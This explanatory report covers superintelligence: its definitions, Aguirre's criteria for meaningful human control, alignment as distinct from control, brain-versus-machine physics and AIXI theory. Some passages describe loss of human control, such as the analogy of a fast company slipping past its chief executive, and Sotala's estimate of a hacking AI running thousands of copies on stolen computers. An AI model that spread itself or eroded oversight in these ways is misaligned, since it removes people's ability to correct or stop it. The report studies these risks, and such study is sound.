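# Machines More Capable Than People: Why They Might Surpass Us and Whether We Could Control Them

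## What "beyond human capacity" means

A transhuman machine is a machine, or a person joined to one, whose abilities extend past the ordinary human range. A post-human machine has general abilities far beyond anything a human being could reach. Neither word has a settled meaning. Writers apply both more often to people than to machines (transhumanism is the movement to enhance human beings with technology), and those who do mean machines rarely say how far past the human range a machine has to be. Most writers on the subject now use "superintelligence" instead. That word has proper definitions, but they differ widely in how capable a machine must be.

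This report covers whether and how machines could surpass people at almost everything, and whether people could still direct or stop such machines.

### Where the idea came from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

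An essay in Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good usually drop that proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which he claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. With both restored, Good reads less like a prophet of doom, because he wanted the machine built. But his condition is odd, because he expected the machine itself to supply the method of control, and people would have to trust its answer before they had any independent means of controlling it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

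The words "transhuman" and "post-human" entered the discussion of machines largely through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) wrote of "transhuman intelligence", "transhuman devices" and a "Post-Human era" that would follow their arrival. He didn't define these terms, but he listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent on its own, or a large network might do so together with its users. Interfaces might bind a person and a computer so closely that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

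Vinge suspected that joining people to computers would be much easier than building an artificial mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human half. He thought that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. So a definition of transhuman machines has to include people working with computers as well as computers alone.

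Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would be no more our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, though he conceded that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. His prediction could still come true, since 2030 is about four years away.

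The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to make "superintelligence" the standard word. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the term as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on the book). Most later writers start from this definition, which concerns only performance. It does not require the intellect to be conscious, whereas Vinge had written of computers that are "awake". Nor does it require a computer, since Bostrom counted improved brains and well-organised groups of people among the possible routes to superintelligence.

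### Faster, more numerous, or better

"Greatly exceeds" could mean several things, and Bostrom separated three of them: speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

In Bostrom's account, as summarised in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. His example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints, is a human brain copied into software and run at ten thousand times its natural rate. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate come to about four and a half years of unbroken thought, which is roughly enough for a thesis. To such a mind, one second of outside time would last nearly three hours. The example assumes that the thesis requires only thinking, since a faster mind would not shorten a summer of field measurements.

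A collective superintelligence gets its advantage from numbers and organisation. The EA Forum's entry on the term gives Bostrom's definition as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. For example, a million copies of one competent program could check a million research papers for errors in the time one copy needs to check one. Work that can't be divided gains much less. *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading-group notes, gives the example of looking up a single fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

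People disagree about how much a collective can achieve through numbers alone, and the evidence in that discussion is thin. One reader of the notes claimed to have counted significant scientific advances per scientist and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on how science organises itself and spreads its results. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. The count came without published data, but the disagreement matters for machines. A group of programs that share what they learn might escape the decline if bad organisation caused it, but they would face the same difficulty as people if the easy discoveries are gone.

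Quality superintelligence is the hardest of the three to define. It is at least as fast as a typical human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, which Bostrom explained by comparison with the gap between people and other animals. Vinge had earlier made the same point about a dog's mind run at enormous speed, doubting that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight. He called mere acceleration "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

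Speed and numbers have units, so "ten times faster" and "ten times as many" are clear statements, but nobody has a unit for how much better one mind is than another. In practice, the three forms may not stay separate for long. Bostrom argued that each could eventually bring about the other two. For example, a fast enough mind would have time to invent a better one. On this view, the forms differ only in what they can do at first.

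### AGI and superintelligence

A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but nobody calls it superintelligent. Company plans and research programmes now use the term "superintelligence", and they need a clearer threshold than Bostrom's. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a threshold.

They begin by defining artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than "human-level" may suggest, because the median person is not an expert in most things. No real system will reach that level on every task at once. Current models already outperform people in many respects, but they consider these models still not general enough, so the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks when it reaches the median level on the rest.

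Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must be superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each surpasses people in only one domain. A machine that surpassed people in many domains would still not qualify unless those domains covered nearly everything people do.

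They then raise the standard of comparison from a person to an institution. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should work faster than they do, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Even ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 working years over the decade, so the ASI would have to beat the output of an entire research field or a large corporation in about a year. The definition also limits the experts to the technology and learning of 2010, because experts with unlimited technology could build a superintelligence, hand it the problem, and so never lose.

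Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, under which a system would count as an ASI only if adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference to the results. They set it aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had no more thinking to contribute, somebody would still have to direct the system toward things that people find worthwhile. Their scale also has no name for a system that matches human experts in every field without surpassing them, which would be more than an AGI and less than an ASI.

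This bar is much higher than Bostrom's. A system that greatly outperforms any individual at everything but loses to a well-run institute of twenty thousand people would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's general definition but not under DeepMind's. People who use different definitions can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived.

### Control and alignment

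The phrase "meaningful human control" comes mostly from debates over autonomous weapons, as McCoy, Burkell and colleagues note in *On Meaningful Human Control in High-Stakes Machine-Human Partnerships*. Broadly, it is people's practical ability to understand, redirect, limit, overrule and stop a system. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, carries it over to superintelligence in *Control Inversion* (2025) and requires five properties:

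- comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
- goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- behavioural boundaries: they can set limits on what it does, and the limits hold;
- decision override: they can reverse a particular decision;
- emergency shutdown: they can switch it off.

Each demand in Aguirre's standard is modest on its own, and people make most of them of any dangerous machine. This matters because he proposes the standard while arguing that no superintelligence built on present lines would meet it, which might raise the suspicion that he set it too high. Comprehensibility is harder to apply than the other demands because it comes in degrees. The owner of a strong chess program can stop it, overrule it or reprogram it to lose, but may still not understand why it made a particular move.

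People may also have formal power over a system without being able to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds three practical conditions for control: the people responsible must know enough to see that something is going wrong, have time to act, and have a way to halt or limit the system that works in practice. A person may approve a decision without being able to judge it, and an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. On this view, control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, and putting a person somewhere in the chain does not establish it. People also don't need to approve every action by hand if tight permissions and automatic monitoring preserve their ability to step in.

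Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, whereas control concerns what people can do about the system, whatever it pursues. The forum essay *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* explains the difference with two racing drivers. One wants to win but also to avoid hurting bystanders, while the other wants to win badly enough to risk hurting them. If the organisers have put up no protection, control is missing in both cases, however decent the first driver is. Good barriers would protect the crowd from either driver.

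Aguirre argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned machine, using an analogy that Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research. In the analogy, a company runs 50 times faster than its chief executive, so while she sleeps for eight hours, it gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Her staff are loyal and mean well, but they cannot wait for her to make every decision, so they find ways around her and gradually take on more of the real authority. She has lost control of the company even though nobody has rebelled and it may still be doing what she would have wanted.

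Whether that loss matters depends on how sure people can be that the machine is aligned. If its aims are right and stay right, people lose their say and perhaps little else. If its aims are slightly wrong, people would need control to notice and correct them. Good's "docile" machine was supposed to provide both alignment and control, because it would help people and also explain how to restrain it.

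### Evidence about machines that do not yet exist

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test one. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the uncertainty. The first is to extrapolate from today's systems and trends, at the risk that a real superintelligence turns out very different. The second is to start from the mathematics of the best possible intelligent agent, which sets an upper limit on what any machine could do but remains far from AI practice.

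Physical measurements of signal speed, energy and size can show that hardware could outperform the brain, but not that anyone knows how to write the software. Studies of particular designs, such as copying a brain, examine the engineering in more detail and show which steps are still missing. Mathematical proofs are the most certain evidence but often the hardest to apply, because a theorem about an idealised agent covers a real machine only if the machine satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

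Controlled experiments and the records of working systems have the advantage of studying systems that exist. Researchers can vary one factor at a time, or examine what a deployed system did when it went wrong. But these systems are weaker than the ones in question, so an experimenter who wants to know whether people could supervise something far smarter than themselves has to use a stand-in, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one. Researchers also use growth models to try to project beyond existing systems from assumptions about research and computing, but the results can range from slow to explosive growth depending on a single poorly measured quantity.

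That leaves scenarios and surveys. A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent without showing that it is likely. Surveys record what informed people expect, and informed people can be wrong. Good was as well informed as anyone in 1965, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, but none was built.

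## Physical comparison of brains and digital machines

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from Bostrom's 2014 book of ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. The first is the speed of their components. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a face, therefore can't involve more than about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by running a vast number of them in parallel, which suits pattern recognition, but in many useful algorithms each step has to wait for the one before.

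One processor cycle completes a small piece of arithmetic, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of connections before it fires. The ten-million-fold difference in speed therefore does not mean that a chip thinks that much faster than a person. It only suggests how fast brain-like software might run if somebody could write it.

Signals also travel slowly in the brain, at 120 metres a second or less, whereas processors can exchange them optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. This limits how large a mind can be. Suppose a message must get from any part of a system to any other and back within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 1.2 metres in that time, so the parts can be at most 60 centimetres apart and the whole system can fill no more than 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom put the equivalent for an electronic system at 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size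 of a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up less than two litres, far below even the biological limit. The skull and the body's energy supply limit its size long before signal delay does, but engineers can fill a warehouse with processors.

The brain compares best with digital machines on energy use, since it runs on only about 20 watts. *Brain activity and cognition*, a paper on the thermodynamics of thought, cites measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information processed, and rates this as much more efficient than modern computers. The comparison is loose, because a bit of useful visual information is not the same as a logic operation inside a chip, and the energy used per bit varies between types of neuron.

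### Ten bits a second

People take in and act on information very slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. They start with a fast typist, who produces two words, or 10 characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists depend on that predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

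Finger speed doesn't seem to limit the typist, since people work at similar rates when they only have to memorise information. Competitors in blindfolded speedcubing study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5 bits a second. The round figure of ten is approximate, and Zheng and Meister's own table also gives 39 bits a second for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects.

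A single eye can take in roughly a hundred million times more information than a person acts on. Each of its six million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits altogether. *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that ten billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it through the optic nerve and 100 or fewer reach awareness. Zheng and Meister allow up to a hundred million bits a second in the optic nerve, so the figure for that stage is uncertain, but in both accounts the flow shrinks by a factor of about a hundred million overall.

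*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person removes each second, so these figures don't measure how much the brain computes. Hitting a key harder while typing adds nothing to the rate, because the text stays the same. Likewise, a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a bishop has produced only a few bits.

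Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds. If each character carries one bit, a book of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits, which would take a person three to five hours at Zheng and Meister's rates for reading. Zheng and Meister also predict that machines will excel at every human task, simply because computing power doubles every two years. That doesn't follow from their measurements, since a fast connection and a powerful chip are not much use without software that makes good decisions.

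The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that the narrow channel may even help people. As Genewein and colleagues describe his argument, he compares how much a mind can process internally with how much it can take in and send out, and calls the ratio its "embodiment factor". The ratio is very high for people, so they can't pass on everything they know and have to compress it into abstractions and build models of the world and of each other. A machine that can transmit the raw data may never need to form such abstractions, or may form quite different ones.

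Training on human text seems to give models at least some human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether these are enough. Lawrence's argument is therefore strongest where people have not yet worked out the concepts, such as at the frontier of a science, because a model has none to copy there.

### How much computation the brain performs

Even perfect software would need a computer powerful enough to run it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt to estimate how powerful that computer must be. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and asked how many FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second, would be enough to do any cognitive task that the brain can do. An amount that is enough could still be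 much more than the minimum, just as an old bridge may contain more bricks than a more efficient design would need.

Carlsmith relied most on modelling the signals between brain cells, a method he sets out in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires adds 100 to a million operations per second per neuron, which gives the same range. He thought it plausible that learning would also fit within this range, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling would add little.

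His other methods scale up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, or are based on the brain's energy supply or internal communication.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from image classifiers | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
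| Communication, by analogy with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Energy supply of 20 watts (a ceiling) | 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. These figures differ by a factor of a million, and some of the inputs are weak. He called two of the numbers behind the visual-cortex estimate "very made-up", and he suspected that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned toward low figures.

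In 2020, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan could perform 4 × 10¹⁷, which is above the range that Carlsmith found most plausible. If his central estimate is right, Fugaku could do enough arithmetic per second to match a person, yet nobody could make it do everything a person can. Memory and the speed of moving data could have held it back, but the larger gap was in software and in the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and about a billion times as many to learn how.

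### What software can do that brains cannot

A machine that only matched the brain would still have advantages over people because it would be software. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys these advantages, and Genewein and colleagues give a more recent list of six, all of which grow with computing power. People also benefit from using faster computers, but they can't run their own minds on them.

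**Speed.** Sotala points out that a mind that runs 10% faster than an otherwise equal one gains more than a month of extra thinking every year. But recent computers have become more powerful mainly by adding processors that work in parallel, and Amdahl's law limits the resulting speed-up. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors complete it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster than one. With 95% of the job in parallel, a thousand processors give a speed-up of just under 20, and no number of processors can give more than 20. Sotala adds that extra processors can still let a mind tackle a larger problem in the same time or follow more trains of thought at once.

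Faster thinking does not shorten field measurements or other work that depends on the outside world. Genewein and colleagues allow one exception, for experiments on organisms, economies or the weather that can be simulated accurately enough.

**Memory.** People can hold only four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom warned against comparing this directly with a computer's memory chips, but thought a larger working memory might let a machine grasp intuitively what people must work out laboriously. Long-term memory is harder to compare. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's synapses could store at most 50 terabytes, while a person who memorised at a champion's rate, without sleep, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Bostrom cited a lower estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime, about a billion bits (an eighth of a gigabyte), and either amount would fit on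 a cheap memory stick.

**Copying.** It takes two or three decades to raise and train a worker, and in 2010 raising a child to eighteen cost an American family over $200,000. Copying a digital worker takes only the hardware to run it, and the copy starts with everything the original has learned. Sotala estimated that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware authors could run 12,000 copies of itself on stolen computers. He assumed each copy needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, the same computers would support 120 copies, and at 10¹⁷ only one.

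A program can move to a newer or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running, or spread over several. Its operators can also pause it for years or restore it from a backup. A program can therefore survive the failure of a computer it runs on, whereas the knowledge in a brain is lost when the brain dies.

**Pooled learning.** Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each copy knows whatever any of them has just learned. This requires a shared format, so machines built differently could not simply swap memories. Genewein and colleagues add that watching a recording of someone else's decisions does not always teach a learner what its own actions would cause.

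Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind current AI, thinks pooled learning may be decisive. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), contrasts two ways to build a learning machine. Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be made precisely so that they all perform exactly the same computation. An analogue machine could instead exploit the physical quirks of its own circuits and use very little power, but no two would be alike, so what one learned would work only on that one. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher, which is slow.

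Digital copies avoid this problem. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. When thousands of identical copies receive different data, each calculates how its weights should change. The copies then average those changes and all apply the result, so each benefits from data it has never seen. This works because a given weight plays the same role in every copy. The same contrast leads to the title question in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023). In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton answers that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. The mechanism is real, but the abstract does not measure how large the advantage is.

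The obvious objection to digital machines is that they use more energy than analogue ones. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) adapts a training method that Hinton proposed for analogue hardware, and estimates that suitable circuits would cut energy use by a factor of ten to a hundred. The tests ran in software, however, so the saving is a projection. Noise builds up in analogue circuits, and converting signals to digital form for storage uses much of the power. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) accepts Hinton's view that a network that exploits its own hardware gains efficiency but can't be moved to other hardware. If electricity became scarce enough, the more efficient analogue machines might still be the better choice, at least for jobs that don't need thousands of copies to learn together.

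Someone could accept every item on these lists and still doubt the conclusion. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), examined whether the advantages on Sotala's list would be decisive. He found the case reasonably powerful but incomplete, because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. For example, they can set off a runaway process of improvement only if they make a machine better at designing machines, and a perfect memory might do little for that. He also doubted that copies would cooperate perfectly, since a capacity for self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine. Pooled learning partly answers his challenge because it would help with almost any skill, including machine design, but only where there is data to learn from.

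### The limits set by physics

Landauer's principle sets a physical limit on computers. Erasing one bit, which means resetting a memory cell to a known state whatever it held before, must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that ran on the brain's 20 watts at that temperature could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

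The ceiling in Carlsmith's table follows from this, on the generous assumption that each arithmetic operation erases only one bit. Carlsmith lowers it to about 10²¹ for operations on eight-bit numbers and about 10¹⁹ for the multiplying circuits in use when he wrote. The ceiling does not strictly limit the brain, which need not work through steps that erase bits as a computer's arithmetic does. In theory, even a very complicated computation can erase very few bits. The ceiling also does not limit a machine's total performance, since a data centre that draws 20 megawatts uses a million times as much power as the brain.

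Landauer's principle shows how much room there is for improvement. The blowfly's neurons use about 17 million times the Landauer minimum energy per bit, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is about one seven-millionth of the 20-watt ceiling. So physics appears to permit machines far more efficient than brains, though it doesn't show how to build them.

Two other limits are even further beyond the reach of any foreseeable computer. Bremermann's limit on the rate of computation is the energy contained in a piece of matter divided by Planck's constant, or about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain. For a kilogram of matter inside a ball 20 centimetres across, it is about 10⁴² bits, whereas Zheng and Meister's upper limit for the brain's synapses is 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

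The speed of light matters much sooner, because it forces a trade-off between how fast a machine thinks and how large it can be. Bostrom's dwarf planet could act as a single system only if a delay of ten milliseconds was acceptable. A mind that ran ten thousand times faster than a person would experience that delay as 100 seconds. For the delay to seem like ten milliseconds to that mind, a signal would have to make the round trip in one microsecond, which limits the machine to 150 metres across. A large building full of processors would fit within that limit, but a larger machine would have to think more slowly or divide into parts that act partly on their own.

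Genewein and colleagues list further constraints on any superintelligence, including imprecise measurements, the energy and time it takes to rearrange matter, and limits from logic and complexity theory. They concede that it is hard to tell from such general limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

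## Formal theories of the highest possible intelligence

The laws of physics allow hardware far more powerful than the brain, but they don't settle how good the software could be. Some computer scientists have approached that question mathematically. They define intelligence as a score, then work out which agent (anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them) would score highest.

### A score across all computable tasks

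In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, each time an agent acts, its environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, so the environment sets the task. A chess environment, for example, might reward only a win.

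An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

- Υ(π), "upsilon of pi", is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
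- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record itself. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

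The environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the best explanation is the simplest one that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

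On this scale the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can use. The theory defines the top of the scale, but Legg and Hutter could not say how far below it people are. They expected a person to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score higher than people.

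### AIXI, the highest-scoring agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It chooses each action in four steps.

1. **Hypotheses.** AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible account of the world it is in.
2. **Simplicity prior.** Before it has observed anything, it gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable.
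3. **Updating.** After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
4. **Planning.** It works through every possible future, averages the rewards using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose a lamp flashes red or green. One hypothesis, with a complexity of 2 bits, is that the colours are random. Another, with 5 bits, is that the lamp repeats red, red, green. AIXI gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32, so it begins by favouring randomness eight to one. Each flash that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds, because that flash had only a 50% chance under the random hypothesis. After three such flashes the odds are even, and after ten they are 128 to one for the pattern, though a single flash of the wrong colour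 would eliminate it.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can expect more reward on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins the note, and by the thirteenth an intelligent player will say it every time. But the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, so a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive.

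Genewein and colleagues add that a specialised program could beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, but that AIXI would overtake it as the set grew broader, provided both had the same training data. Because AIXI is a method of learning, they think it is fairer to compare it with a language model's design and training procedure than with the finished model.

No computer can run AIXI. To find K(μ), it would have to check whether any shorter program describes the same environment, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever finish (the halting problem). *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves the stronger result that no algorithm can even give provisional answers that eventually settle on AIXI's choices, as is possible for some uncomputable quantities. Such an algorithm does exist for an agent whose expected reward is within a chosen small amount of the best possible,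 but its user has no general way of knowing when an answer is final.

### How the weights affect the ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer whose language is used. For example, suppose there are only two tasks, and in one language they have complexities of 2 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Another language has a short command for the second task and none for the first, which swaps the complexities and therefore the weights.

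| | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Total with 2 and 5 bits | Total with 5 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.244 |
| Agent B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.050 |

In the first language, A's total is 0.6/4 + 0.9/32, which is lower than B's. In the second, with both agents unchanged, A scores nearly five times as much as B.

The usual defence is that any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant. That is enough for many theorems, but each bit of change in complexity changes the corresponding weight by a factor of two. A three-bit change, which is a factor of eight, reversed the ranking in the example, and a 100-bit translator would allow a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew about the problem and expected it to matter little for highly intelligent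 machines, so long as the reference machine was simple.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how heavily an agent's intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference machine in the worst case. In one example, the agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none, and the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action. A measure built this way can put AIXI near the bottom if AIXI itself uses a different reference machine. Other choices put an agent that does nothing almost at the top.

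A bad reference machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly. Leike and Hutter give a large weight to the hypothesis that breaking some rule brings zero reward forever. While AIXI obeys the rule, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so no observation counts against it. AIXI therefore keeps obeying unless it already expects almost no reward from doing so. If the rule is to follow a prediction method that gets every third binary digit right, AIXI gets a third right, whereas tossing a coin would get half right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI, from acting at all.

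Extra exploration reduces the problem, but the best-known agent that explores more must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A rigged language that makes AIXI obey the rule whenever it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary language, so requiring easy translation into an ordinary language would not exclude it. Nobody has found a natural choice of reference machine.

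The weights given to different tasks wouldn't matter if one agent did better than another at every task. This never happens over all computable environments, because for any agent Leike and Hutter can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. But it could happen over the much smaller set of tasks that people care about. So the objection that rankings depend on the weights applies to a claim that a machine has more universal intelligence than people, but not to a claim that it surpasses them at virtually everything they do.

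If a measure of intelligence gave no preference to simplicity, no agent would rank above another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average, because for every problem in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks. Critics have used this "no free lunch" theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simpler problems more weight.

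The reply is sound, but it depends entirely on the preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Still, the no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to think that people are hard to surpass. If all problems counted equally, people would do no better than random guessers. They do better in the actual world, so it must have regularities that a machine could exploit too.

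### From a higher score to a working machine

Whatever the reference machine, no computable agent reaches AIXI's score, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. So for any program, another scores higher. If a computer could in principle simulate human behaviour, some programs must also outscore every person.

But this doesn't show that anyone could build such a program. The proof uses a table that lists AIXI's choice for every possible situation up to a fixed number of steps. It ignores later steps because it assumes their rewards count for little. Even with only two possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general method for filling them in. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, so long as it performs well. That is reasonable in a definition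 of intelligence, but anyone forecasting what machines will do has to consider how large the machine would be and whether anyone could find the program.

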